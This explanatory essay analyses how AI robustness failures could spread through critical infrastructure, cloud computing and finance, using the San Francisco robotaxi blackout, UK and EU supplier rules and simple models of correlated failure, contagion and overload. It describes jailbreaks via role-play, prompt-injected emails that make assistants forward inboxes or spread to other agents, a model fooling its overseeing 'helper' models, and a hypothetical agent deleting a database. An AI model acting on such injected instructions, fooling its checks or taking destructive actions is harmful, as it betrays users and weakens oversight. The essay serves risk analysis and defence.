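# How failures of AI robustness could spread through critical infrastructure and computing

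## Robustness failures, and what makes one systemic

Modern AI systems learn their behaviour from examples. They usually do well on inputs that resemble those examples, but they can go badly wrong on inputs that do not, or that somebody has designed to mislead them. Robustness is the ability to keep working on such inputs. A robustness failure occurs when a model behaves wrongly because its input differs from its training data or was crafted by an attacker.

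Many such failures stay small, as when a chatbot gives one bad answer and a person ignores it. The stakes are higher when organisations connect models to critical infrastructure, the services whose loss would seriously harm a society, such as power, water, transport, payments and communications. Some of these connections are to operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment like pumps and circuit breakers. Others are to computational workloads, which include both the jobs that data centres and cloud services run and the work of scheduling, deploying and repairing those jobs. A failure in either setting may stay in one place, affect many systems at once, or spread from one system to the next.

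Robustness is narrower than safety. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, treats safety as not causing harm and robustness as staying reliable under bad conditions. On this view, robustness is often necessary for safety but never enough, because a model that reliably carries out a harmful order is robust but unsafe.

### Three everyday cases

A few stickers on a stop sign can lead a self-driving car's vision system to read it as a yield sign, an example from Radanliev, Santos and Maple's *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*. The altered sign is a perturbed input, meaning one with a small change, often too slight for people to notice, that causes the model to give a different answer. Models can also fail without tampering, because glare, snow or a dead traffic light can produce inputs unlike their training data.

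A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user who is refused instructions for building a weapon can sometimes get them by asking the chatbot to play a character who would answer. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives two explanations in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning: training a model to follow instructions conflicts with training it to refuse, and an oddly worded or encoded request can fall outside the model's safety training even though the model can still interpret it correctly.

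In a prompt injection attack, which NIST calls indirect prompt injection, the instructions come from someone other than the user. For example, an email might contain a hidden line telling the assistant that sorts a person's email to forward the inbox to a stranger. The assistant may comply, because a language model receives instructions and data as one stretch of text and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from a stranger's. NIST compares this to a decades-old flaw in database software.

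Researchers usually measure attacks by attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a test's rules. An attack transfers if it was found against one model and also works on another.

### When the model can act

When a chatbot goes wrong, it produces bad text that a person still has to read and act on. An AI agent is a model that takes actions itself through tools, such as running commands, sending messages or changing settings, so its errors can take effect without that step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that agents act with little or no human oversight.

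Agents run in a loop. Software sends the model a prompt, the model replies with the name of a tool and instructions for using it, and the software runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. A malicious line on a web page can therefore lead to a command being run on a server, and an early misreading carries into every later step. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tools add both ways to attack an agent and possible consequences. Radanliev and colleagues describe errors passing from perception to decision to action, but they based this framework for agents on a literature review, and their own experiments covered only two image classifiers.

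Agents often read what other agents write, so an attack on one can spread to others. NIST describes a malicious email that instructs an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in its owner's contact list, whose own assistants may read them. In epidemiological terms, the reproduction number is the average number of further systems that one compromised system compromises, and an outbreak grows while that number stays above one.

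### Common-mode failure and cascade

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) traces it through the bank runs of the 1930s and the crisis of 2008. One definition it cites is the risk that an entire system breaks down, rather than just parts of it. Another is the risk that a single event causes successive losses along a chain of institutions.

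In a common-mode failure, several systems fail together because they share a weakness. These failures usually arise in a monoculture, where many systems are built on the same component or on components with the same weaknesses. Much current AI is a monoculture in this sense, since many companies build products on a small number of general-purpose models. NIST warns that one model's vulnerabilities can reach a wide range of applications. Hacker and colleagues point out that separate models with similar training data or designs may also fail together.

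In a cascade, one system fails and causes the failure of others that depend on it or take over its load. Fraunhofer's *Cascading Effect* quotes the North American grid regulator, which defines a cascade as the "uncontrolled successive loss of system elements" after an incident at any location.

A blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 involved both mechanisms without an attacker. Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark. Some of the hundreds of driverless taxis that Waymo runs in the city stopped at the dark lights and stayed there. Others stopped in the middle of junctions, and drivers swerved around them.

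According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally request a confirmation check first. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. A spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed responses added to congestion on already overloaded streets. The outage had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and these cars rely on contact with remote staff.

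The common-mode part of the failure was that the cars responded in the same way to the same surprise. Cars at opposite ends of the city hesitated because each faced a dark signal, and no car's hesitation caused another's. The fact that dozens of cars stopped within the same hour is therefore not enough to show a cascade. The failure did cascade in the queue, where each request lengthened the wait for the rest, and in the streets, where Stanford CIS noted that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. The test for a cascade is whether the second car would have stopped if the first had kept moving. A car at a separate dark junction would still have stopped, but a car stuck behind a stalled taxi would not.

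Either mechanism can occur alone. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, when the same cars faced the same unexpected conditions and no damaging backlog followed. A single taxi with a flat tyre can hold up a street full of working vehicles. It is unclear how much the robotaxis added to San Francisco's gridlock. Waymo, which has an obvious interest in the answer, mainly blames the number of dead traffic signals.

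### How a systemic failure differs from a jailbreak

When a user jailbreaks a chatbot to get help writing malicious software, the user supplies the input deliberately and gets what they wanted. Other people are harmed only if the user goes on to act. In prompt injection, a third party supplies the input, and NIST notes that the user is often the one harmed. In San Francisco, the input was a dark traffic light that nobody had supplied, and those who suffered included drivers who had never ordered a robotaxi. Unlike a jailbreak, a systemic failure can begin without anyone trying to cause it, for example with a fire in a substation.

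Harm from jailbreaks also tends to add up case by case. A thousand people may use the same trick, but each has to find it, use it and do something with the result, which gives defenders some chance to notice along the way. Systemic harm can happen all at once, and the total can exceed the sum of the parts. Hacker and colleagues count this among their four criteria for systemic risk, alongside scale, possible irreversibility and interconnection. One stopped taxi is a nuisance, but Axios raised the prospect of hundreds stopping during an earthquake, flood or fire.

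Fixing the model helps more after a jailbreak than after a systemic failure. A developer who blocks a jailbreak prevents its further use, though whatever the model already produced stays in circulation and somebody may find another trick. NIST judged in 2025 that models remained highly vulnerable, and suggested that designers assume a model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. After a systemic failure, a corrected model does not restart the services that have stopped. If an agent has deleted a database, for example, a better version of the agent does not bring back the records those services need. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group that wants the government to designate the AI sector as critical infrastructure, argues that no single firm can defend alone against a weakness that spans several companies. Uniform software can make the fix simpler, however. It exposed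 every Waymo car to the same surprise, but it also let the company prepare one update for the whole fleet.

A developer can largely handle recovery from a jailbreak by banning accounts and fixing vulnerabilities, but recovery from a systemic failure has to happen in some order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts protective measures into those that resist a shock, absorb it, help a society recover from it, and adapt to prevent the next one. It finds little evidence so far on how well any of them work for AI. Waymo's response covered most of these categories. The company paused service and had cars pull over, brought them back to depots in waves, and then changed the software. Stanford CIS pointed out that clearing such a jam may require freeing certain cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Sometimes one service can't recover until another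 does. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

An isolated failure can do more harm than a systemic one. If one jailbreak gave a novice working help with a biological weapon, the result could kill far more people than a day of gridlock, even if no other model failed. Several developers have released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices in this way, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This does not show that any model has given such help, but it is reason enough not to rank harms by whether they spread through computers.

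The EU's AI Act ties "systemic risk" to the most capable general-purpose models, and its accompanying code of practice lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under that heading. The bioweapon jailbreak is therefore systemic in the legal sense even if it disrupts no computers. Hacker and colleagues object that a definition based on a single model's capabilities contradicts decades of finance research, which focuses on how components interact. The financial meaning is more useful for infrastructure because it focuses on shared parts and connections.

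A shared weakness does not necessarily lead to catastrophe. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept that failures may become correlated when essential institutions depend on shared models. But they require separate evidence for the initial failure, its spread, the collapse of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover.

### From software monoculture to vulnerable AI

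Concern about shared weaknesses in computing is older than today's AI. In September 2003, seven security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), a warning about Microsoft Windows, which made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States the year before. They argued that an attack on computers threatens a whole society only if the target is unique and indispensable, like an emergency call centre, or if the attack cascades from machine to machine. Defenders can concentrate on protecting unique targets, but cascades are harder to stop. The worms of the time, self-copying programs such as Slammer and Nimda, spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

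The most durable point Geer and his co-authors made is that a spare machine gives little protection against an attack on a flaw it shares with the original. Spares do protect against random faults, because two machines seldom break by chance at the same moment. To guard against shared flaws, they wanted diversity, meaning different kinds of computers and operating systems. Later researchers formalized the argument.

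The publisher was a trade association that had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, so readers had some reason for suspicion. One critic, quoted in *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, replied that any popular system attracts attackers and that the real weakness was interconnection. Geer agreed that the brand didn't matter: "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad." Each was stressing one part of the problem, since a worm needs both a flaw that many machines share and a connection to carry it between them.

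Twenty years later FAR AI, a research non-profit, made a related case about machine learning in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Its best guess was that a moderately resourced attacker could exploit every contemporary system that does a non-trivial task. Image classifiers were still vulnerable nearly a decade after researchers first described the problem, and superhuman systems were vulnerable too. FAR AI's researchers had trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Without any adjustment, the same attack won only about 3% of games against two other strong Go programs. That is better than human professionals manage, but it shows that an attack can be much less effective against systems it wasn't trained to beat.

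The essay set a low bar for solving the problem, since a solution only had to prevent attackers from causing catastrophes in practice. It estimated a 20% chance that someone would solve it before transformative AI (roughly, AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did), a 45% chance that this would happen only afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. These are subjective guesses from March 2023, and the field has changed a great deal since then.

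*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* focused less on infrastructure than on "helper" models, which developers use to train or check a more powerful model, and which that model might learn to fool. It predicted that a large fraction of world output would one day depend on vulnerable systems, and it mentioned a possible collapse into chaos as AI systems repeatedly exploit one another. But it did not predict that catastrophe would follow directly from attacks on deployed AI. Its preferred remedy was to design for failure by keeping systems apart and using several independent checks of different kinds. Similar models can still all be wrong together because attacks often transfer between them, which is the same problem seen in 2003.

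## How far infrastructure and computing depend on AI

The harm a robustness failure can do depends partly on how much authority the model has. An AI system can advise a person, carry out an action once a person approves it, or act alone. In a grid control room, for example, a model might warn the operator that a power line is about to overheat, plan how to shift load to another line and wait for approval, or shift the load itself. If a faulty sensor misled the model, a model that only advises would raise a false alarm, while one that acts alone could overload a healthy line.

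*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system fully autonomous when it can make and carry out decisions without human approval. It also warns that people who approve an AI's suggestions may start to do so without judging them. A company could then truthfully report that a person approves every action, even though the AI is in effect acting alone.

Most published figures count how many organisations or people use AI, and "use" can mean different levels of adoption. In a 2025 MIT study that ARI cites, 60% of the organisations surveyed had evaluated business-grade generative AI tools, but only 5% had put one into production.

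### Software and data centres

AI's role in programming is fairly well documented. ARI cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said AI wrote about 30% of the company's code. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, reported that its Copilot assistant wrote an average of 46% of code across all languages, presumably among developers who use it. Microsoft sells these tools and has a reason to quote high numbers. But coding models have improved so much since these figures came out that the figures are more likely to be too low for late 2026 than too high.

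None of these figures shows who makes the decisions. Developers count as daily users whether they accept a suggested line, review a whole change written by an agent, or let the agent deploy the change.

Relying on code that a model wrote is also different from relying on a running model. The code keeps working if the AI company's servers go down. But a mistake that the model tends to repeat can end up in many programs, and it stays in each one until somebody finds and fixes it.

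In cloud operations, AI security tools detect malicious activity and unusual events, work that began with scanning security logs in the 1990s. Newer tools can also fix weaknesses in code. The available descriptions cover what these tools can do better than what companies let them do, so it is unclear how many cloud operators let them change a live system without human approval.

Google has described how it moved from AI advice to autonomous AI control of cooling in its own data centres. In 2016 a model recommended cooling settings, which staff checked and applied. By 2018 a model adjusted the cooling directly, within limits that a separate local system enforced, and operators could take back control at any time. Google also reported in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had written a rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing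 capacity. Engineers could read that rule before they used it, and the scheduler can apply it without running a model. These are Google's accounts of its own systems, and they don't show how common either arrangement is elsewhere.

### Finance

Two UK financial regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, asked more directly about autonomy in their third survey of AI in UK finance, published in November 2024. According to the summary in *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026), about three quarters of firms were using AI and another tenth planned to within three years. General-purpose models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. Most uses involved some autonomous decision-making, but only a small fraction were fully autonomous.

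That figure comes closest to distinguishing AI that advises from AI that acts, though "some degree" could mean anything from sorting applications to rejecting them. The survey is also two years old, and AI agents have become much more capable since.

More recent figures from the euro area show wider use, with nearly nine in ten significant banks already using generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said in autumn 2026 that most current uses involved limited autonomy, but that agents were beginning to take on more discretion, for example in trading strategies. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech from June 2026, Breeden expected finance to become more autonomous quickly, with agents buying things for consumers and devising and executing trades.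 This forecast doesn't show how many firms had already given agents that authority.

A model can act alone without being an agent in the modern sense. US financial institutions have relied on AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, according to a 2024 Treasury report that ARI cites. When such a model blocks a suspicious card payment at the till, nobody has time to approve the decision. By contrast, many of the uses of generative AI that 120 chief financial officers described in a 2025 McKinsey survey were advisory, such as retrieving data, writing reports and running forecasts. Those officers ran company finance departments, so the survey provides little evidence of how banks process payments.

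### Power grids and other operational technology

Grid equipment worked automatically long before modern AI. A protective relay can open a circuit breaker in a fraction of a second, but it follows rules that engineers have set and tested. The newer risk arises when a learned model takes over part of that control, because its behaviour is harder to predict.

Much of the AI use that ARI describes on the grid is less directly involved in controlling equipment. Energy companies use it to predict which equipment needs maintenance, spot unusual events and manage energy use. ARI also cites a 2024 US Department of Energy report, which found that researchers and companies had long used machine learning to analyse data from sensors, meters and power plants. Generative AI has extended these uses to planning, permitting and grid operations. The department's researchers warned that general-purpose models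 can give varying answers unless engineers take precautions. ARI's account of the energy sector doesn't give the number of utilities using AI or distinguish those that require an operator's approval from those that don't.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. It cautiously describes agents as "increasingly proposed" for such work and finds a mismatch between what operators need and what benchmarks test. Several research groups have built prototypes for grid control rooms, but a prototype in a simulator doesn't show that a utility depends on agents.

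Driverless taxis are a clearer example of AI acting alone on physical equipment, as the San Francisco blackout showed. Regulators tend to require testing and certification before companies can use such systems. Reed and colleagues note that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for what is in effect a driving test for the vehicle. A general-purpose agent is harder to test this way because its user sets only the goal and the agent chooses the means, so a test of one task may reveal little about what it will do in another.

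### A few suppliers behind many users

Few companies develop general-purpose models, and Shelby argues that the infrastructure beneath those models is even more concentrated. A bank that switches from one developer's model to another's might therefore still depend on the same cloud. Cloud providers also sell ready-made AI that other businesses adapt for their own products.

Organisations may not know that they share a supplier. A bank could buy customer-service software from one company and fraud-detection software from another, without realising that both products send requests to the same model. Reed and colleagues describe a supply chain in which a developer trains a model, one or more companies adapt it, and the bank uses the result. Companies along the chain may keep known flaws confidential or not notice that they have created a risk, and other risks appear only when the parts work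 together.

Surveys can miss organisations' indirect dependence on AI models. If a bank doesn't know which model its software supplier uses, it can't report that model to a regulator. Even a bank with a complete list of its own suppliers can't tell how many competitors rely on the same ones. Published counts of direct customers may therefore understate how many organisations a single model could affect.

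The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, included a chapter on single points of failure. It warned that if organisations in critical sectors such as finance and healthcare relied on a small number of models, one flaw could disrupt many of them at the same time. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, has no such chapter. It focuses more narrowly on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and its chapters on systemic risk cover labour markets and human autonomy. This change in focus doesn't mean the risk has fallen. The 2026 edition estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, but that figure doesn't measure how many power companies or payment systems would stop if one of those AI systems failed.

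Outside suppliers caused a third of technology failures in European finance, according to the first annual report under the EU's financial resilience law (reported in Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The figure covers technology suppliers in general, so it helps explain why regulators worry about dependence but doesn't measure how much AI adds to it. Concentration among suppliers also raises the chance of extreme losses.

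### Britain's rules for critical suppliers

Britain's Critical Third Parties regime took effect on 1 January 2025. It lets the Treasury designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA then jointly oversee the supplier's critical services.

In July 2026 the UK Treasury designated its first four critical third parties, companies from the Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle groups. They were the largest cloud providers to UK finance, according to HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026). On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). None of the nine is a specialist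 AI developer.

Designated suppliers must identify and manage risks to their critical services, and keep regulators and customers informed during a major incident. They must also submit yearly self-assessments showing that they comply, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026). The regulators can gather information and assess how well the services would withstand disruption, but their oversight covers only services that matter to the whole financial system. Several of the designated cloud companies also sell AI models, and designation alone doesn't mean that regulators will examine those models.

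Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* recounts that Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the government in January 2026 to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year. The government has so far acted only on the part of that request about cloud providers. After the July designations, the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said there "may come a time" when the government needed to consider specific AI firms. The Treasury expects to designate only a small number of suppliers.

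The FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services* states that banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. New rules from 18 March 2027 will require reporting on operational incidents and suppliers, which should help regulators spot shared dependence they can't see now.

### The EU's financial resilience law

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial institutions to manage technology risks, report incidents, test their resilience and control their relationships with suppliers. These duties also apply to AI systems that support financial services, because the law counts them as technology.

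DORA also lets EU regulators designate critical suppliers. They started with the registers in which financial institutions record their technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The registers give regulators a view across the sector that no single bank has, although it is easier to identify a direct supplier from a contract than the AI model that supplier uses. In November 2025 they named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The regulators can investigate and inspect these companies, recommend changes and, in some circumstances, impose fines.

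Anthropic and OpenAI were not on the list. At a Paris conference on 2 December 2026, officials indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. The officials set no timetable and announced no new designations.

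Neither DORA nor the UK regime is well suited to a model that keeps running while giving wrong answers. UK rules require financial firms to set an "impact tolerance", the most disruption to an important service that they could accept. Shelby gives the example of a bank whose credit-scoring model starts to misjudge applicants after the bank begins serving a new group of customers. The model still processes every application on time, so the bank's monitoring shows the service working normally and no breach of a tolerance measured in hours of downtime.

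Many robustness failures would make a model's output wrong without taking any system offline. A crafted input could, for example, cause several banks' models to approve fraudulent payments. Shelby wants firms to monitor the quality of a model's output and decide in advance how much error counts as a failure. The UK rules already let firms define a tolerance by the extent of a disruption as well as its duration, so part of the problem is how firms apply them.

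### The AI Act and guidance for physical equipment

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating wrong answers. It classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Providers must document these systems, manage the quality of their training data, allow for human oversight and show that the systems comply. The Act also makes robustness a legal duty by requiring an appropriate level of accuracy and protection against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

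Those duties were due to apply from August 2026. On 7 May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The delay still needed formal adoption when Shelby wrote in July.

The phrase "safety component" may leave out many systems that people depend on. A model that monitors water pressure to prevent an accident could qualify, while one that forecasts electricity demand or assigns jobs in a data centre might not. The high-risk rules also apply to each system separately. If ten utilities each installed a compliant product based on the same model, a flaw in that model could still affect all ten. Shelby makes a similar point about finance, where a firm can use an accurate, well-documented system and still have no way to continue if its supplier becomes unavailable.

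In December 2025, US and Australian cyber agencies and several allied countries published joint guidance on AI in operational technology more broadly. It advises operators to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it for a given task, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. The agencies want people to remain responsible for safety decisions. They also encourage operators to ask equipment vendors where their products contain AI, which addresses the problem of hidden models.

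However, the guidance is voluntary and is written for individual operators. A water company that follows it may learn which model is in its own equipment, but it won't learn how many other water companies have the same one. No operator has to disclose how much authority it has given a model.

### The call to make AI a critical infrastructure sector

In August 2026 ARI called on the US president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. The sector would include model developers, data centres that run AI, makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI to customers. The designation would let the government choose a lead agency, define which organisations belong to the sector and coordinate their defence. ARI also wants Congress to authorise the executive branch to set minimum security standards.

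ARI lists mapping the sector's assets among the benefits of designation. A government map of which services rely on which models could reveal dependence that individual companies can't see. Its usefulness would depend on whether the government asked users what their models can do, as well as asking developers who their customers are.

ARI's case that AI is already critical infrastructure is weaker. US law reserves that term for systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health or safety. Much of ARI's evidence on adoption is usage figures from 2024 and 2025, such as the share of developers who use AI every day. Those developers might work more slowly without AI, but the figures don't show how many essential services would stop, or whether their operators could still run them manually.

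## Theory of how one weakness causes many failures

If a thousand companies use the same AI model, their systems might fail at different times or all on the same morning, so the number of companies doesn't show how the failures would combine. Simple mathematical models describe how systems can fail together. The systems may share a flaw, an attack may spread from one to the next, or those still running after a failure may take on more work than they can handle. These mathematical models are older than today's AI, and some of their assumptions fit it poorly.

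### A shared weakness

Suppose that N systems each have a probability p of failing in a given month. The expected number of failures is Np, whether or not the systems have anything in common. A shared weakness changes the spread around that average. Let r be the correlation between any two systems' failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The variance of the number of failures is then

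Np(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

The part before the multiplication sign is the variance for independent systems. The rest accounts for correlation between pairs of systems. Each system pairs with N − 1 others, and every correlated pair adds a little variance, so even a small r matters when N is large.

If each of 1,000 systems has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, the expected number of failures is ten, whether or not the failures are correlated. If the systems fail independently, the standard deviation is about 3, and the chance of 30 or more failures in a month is below one in a million. A correlation of 0.1 between any two systems' failures raises the standard deviation to about 32. If a shared weakness makes all the systems fail together, there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

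When every system in a fleet shares the same weakness, the fleet can look reliable. An operator who kept monthly records of that last fleet for ten years would have a 30% chance of seeing no failures.

The correlation alone doesn't determine the chance of a total failure. In one fleet of 1,000 systems with r = 0.1, conditions that cause roughly 109 failures might occur in about one month in eleven, with no failures in other months. That fleet is very unlikely to lose every system at once. Another fleet of the same size, with the same p and r, might lose about nine systems in an ordinary month and all 1,000 in one month out of a thousand.

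The same arithmetic supports the argument by Geer and colleagues that spare machines give little protection against a shared flaw. If two controllers each have a 1% chance of failing in a given month, and their failures are independent, both fail in about one month out of 10,000. If their failures have a correlation of 0.1, both fail in about one month out of 900. If every flaw is shared, both fail in one month out of 100, which is as often as a single controller would fail, so the spare gives no protection.

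The formula uses a fixed p, but when failures come from attackers, p may rise as more organisations adopt a model, because attackers prefer popular targets. The blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) called the extra risk of using a common product the "monoculture penalty".

The value of r probably also differs between pairs. Two products built on one model may have different instructions, tools and permissions, so an attack that works on one may fail on the other. The overlap can also vary by attack. Separate attack success rates for each model don't show this overlap, so Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count the fewest distinct attacks needed to compromise most of a group of models.

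### A loss that a larger fleet does not dilute

Banks and insurers reduce risk by pooling many small, separate risks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve economists, examines what happens to this protection when many AI agents share a model.

In the worked example, each agent's own errors cause an average harm of 0.15, in arbitrary units. A shared shock, such as a bad model update, has a 3% chance of occurring and would add 1 to every agent's harm. The expected harm per agent is therefore 0.18. The measure of the risk of a bad outcome is expected shortfall, which here is the average harm across the worst 5% of cases.

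As the fleet grows, the agents' own errors average out to 0.15 each, because larger errors by some agents offset smaller errors by others. The shock doesn't average out, and it is present in three-fifths of the worst 5% of cases, so it adds 0.6 to the expected shortfall. The total therefore approaches 0.75 and stays there however many agents are added. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents gave 0.752. Without the shock, the figure would have fallen towards 0.15.

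The theorem follows almost directly from the assumption that the shock hits every agent. Credit-risk models use the same reasoning for loans that all go bad in a recession. The theorem's usefulness depends on how common such shocks are, and Nagaraj and Lee stress that their numbers are illustrative. They note that an operator may have seen only one fleet-wide event in its history, or none.

The gap between 0.18 and 0.75 also depends on the shock being fairly frequent. If the shock had a probability of one in a thousand, the same formula would give an expected shortfall of 0.17, barely above the expected harm of 0.151. Each agent would still suffer a harm of about 1.15 when the shock came, so a regulator who relied on the average of the worst 5% of cases could overlook the danger.

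For irreversible harm, such as deleting a database that has no backup, Nagaraj and Lee conclude that catching the error afterwards doesn't lower the minimum loss. An operator can lower it by exposing fewer agents to the shock, such as by trying an update on a few agents first, or by making each exposed agent less able to do the damage, such as by removing its permission to delete databases. This conclusion follows partly from the definitions, since detection in the model is assumed to come too late. A monitor that blocked the deletion before it happened would presumably count as prevention.

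Using different models might not remove the problem either. Suppose each agent relies on what its peers write, and so adds a fraction of their average harm to its own. If that fraction is 10%, the average harm rises from 0.15 to 0.167. If it is 60%, the average harm rises to 0.375. Agents that rely on one another more in a crisis would therefore fail together.

Nagaraj and Lee call this extra reliance under stress a conjecture and know of no experiment that has tested it. The closest evidence they cite is somewhat reassuring. In a rerun of a herding experiment, language models ignored their own information to follow the crowd in 0–9% of decisions, compared with roughly 20% for finance professionals.

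### An attack that spreads

Contagion can spread failures without a common trigger, because each compromised system attacks others. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of systems that a compromised system contacts, multiplied by the chance that each attack succeeds. If a compromised agent contacts two others on average and succeeds 63% of the time (the rate in an experiment described later), R is 1.26, and an outbreak can grow when R is above 1.

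Growth slows as more attacks reach agents that are already compromised. If z is the share of the fleet that a large outbreak eventually reaches, then

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

An agent escapes only if no attack on it succeeds. If each compromised agent makes an average of R successful attacks and a share z of the fleet is compromised, each agent receives an average of Rz successful attacks, and its chance of receiving none is e^(−Rz). The compromised share therefore satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), which gives about 38% for R = 1.26.

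Under the model, an outbreak in this example still has only a 38% chance of taking off, because the first few compromised agents may happen to infect nobody. A defender could watch several attacks die out and wrongly conclude that the fleet was safe.

An attack that succeeds only 2% of the time could spread among email assistants that each write to more than 50 others, because R reaches 1 at 50 contacts. With 60 contacts, R would be 1.2 and a large outbreak would reach about 31% of the fleet. Whether an attack spreads therefore depends on the number of contacts as well as the success rate. When R is below 1, outbreaks stay small. At an R of 0.8, they reach five agents on average, whether the fleet has ten thousand or a million.

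A monoculture makes contagion easier, which Freedom to Tinker gave as another reason for the monoculture penalty. Suppose the attack with R = 1.26 worked on only one model and agents contacted one another at random. Large outbreaks would stop once fewer than about 79% of agents used that model, because R would then fall below 1 (0.79 × 1.26 ≈ 1). Partial diversity can therefore help, provided the attack doesn't transfer to other models.

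Separating systems also limits spread. In a fleet with R = 2, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of agents. Nagaraj and Lee found that dividing this fleet into 16 isolated segments limits an outbreak from one starting point to 5% of agents. An attacker who can start an outbreak in every segment can still reach 80% of agents.

The segments have to block persuasive messages between agents as well as conventional hacking. If hacking gives an R of 0.8 and these messages add 0.4, the total is 1.2, but an operator who checked only the network would think the fleet was safe. The two numbers can be added only if an agent persuaded to take a harmful action can then spread the attack by both routes. If it can only pass on the message, neither route is strong enough to cause a large outbreak.

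Several assumptions are doubtful for AI agents. Contacts between agents aren't random, and one agent that writes to a widely read document could reach thousands of others. The malicious message may weaken as agents paraphrase it, or an attacker may improve it as it spreads. Operators may also notice compromised agents and disconnect them before those agents have made all their contacts.

The formula assumes that each attack succeeds or fails independently, but identical agents may respond identically. A 63% success rate could mean that the attack always works on 63% of agents and never on the rest. R would still be 1.26, but a large outbreak would reach only about 24% of the fleet.

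### Overload

Systems can also cause one another to fail without a shared flaw or an attacker. Ten servers running at 85% of capacity do the work of eight and a half at full capacity. If one fails, the other nine can take over its share and run at 94%. If two fail, the remaining eight would have to run at 106%. If another then crashed, the load on the last seven would rise to 121%, and those could quickly fail too.

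How many servers a pool can lose depends on its spare capacity, which in this case is one and a half servers. At 50% load, the same pool could lose five. Running servers close to capacity saves money, but fewer simultaneous failures can then start a cascade.

Overload could spread between AI companies in the same way if one company's model went offline and its customers switched to a rival that was already busy. But a model that gives wrong answers doesn't shift its work elsewhere, because users keep sending it requests. Overload matters mainly when a robustness failure stops a system or creates extra work, as the confirmation requests from Waymo's cars did in San Francisco.

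The example assumes that all the work must be done immediately. A data centre can often postpone a job or refuse some requests, and eight servers facing demand equal to 106% of their capacity could still serve 94% of it. A power grid is less flexible, because supply and demand must match from moment to moment. The calculation can also underestimate the load, because software that automatically resends failed requests adds to it when the servers are already overloaded.

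### Normal accidents

The models above start with a known way for failure to spread. The sociologist Charles Perrow was more concerned with accidents that nobody had foreseen. He developed his theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where small faults combined in ways that confused the operators.

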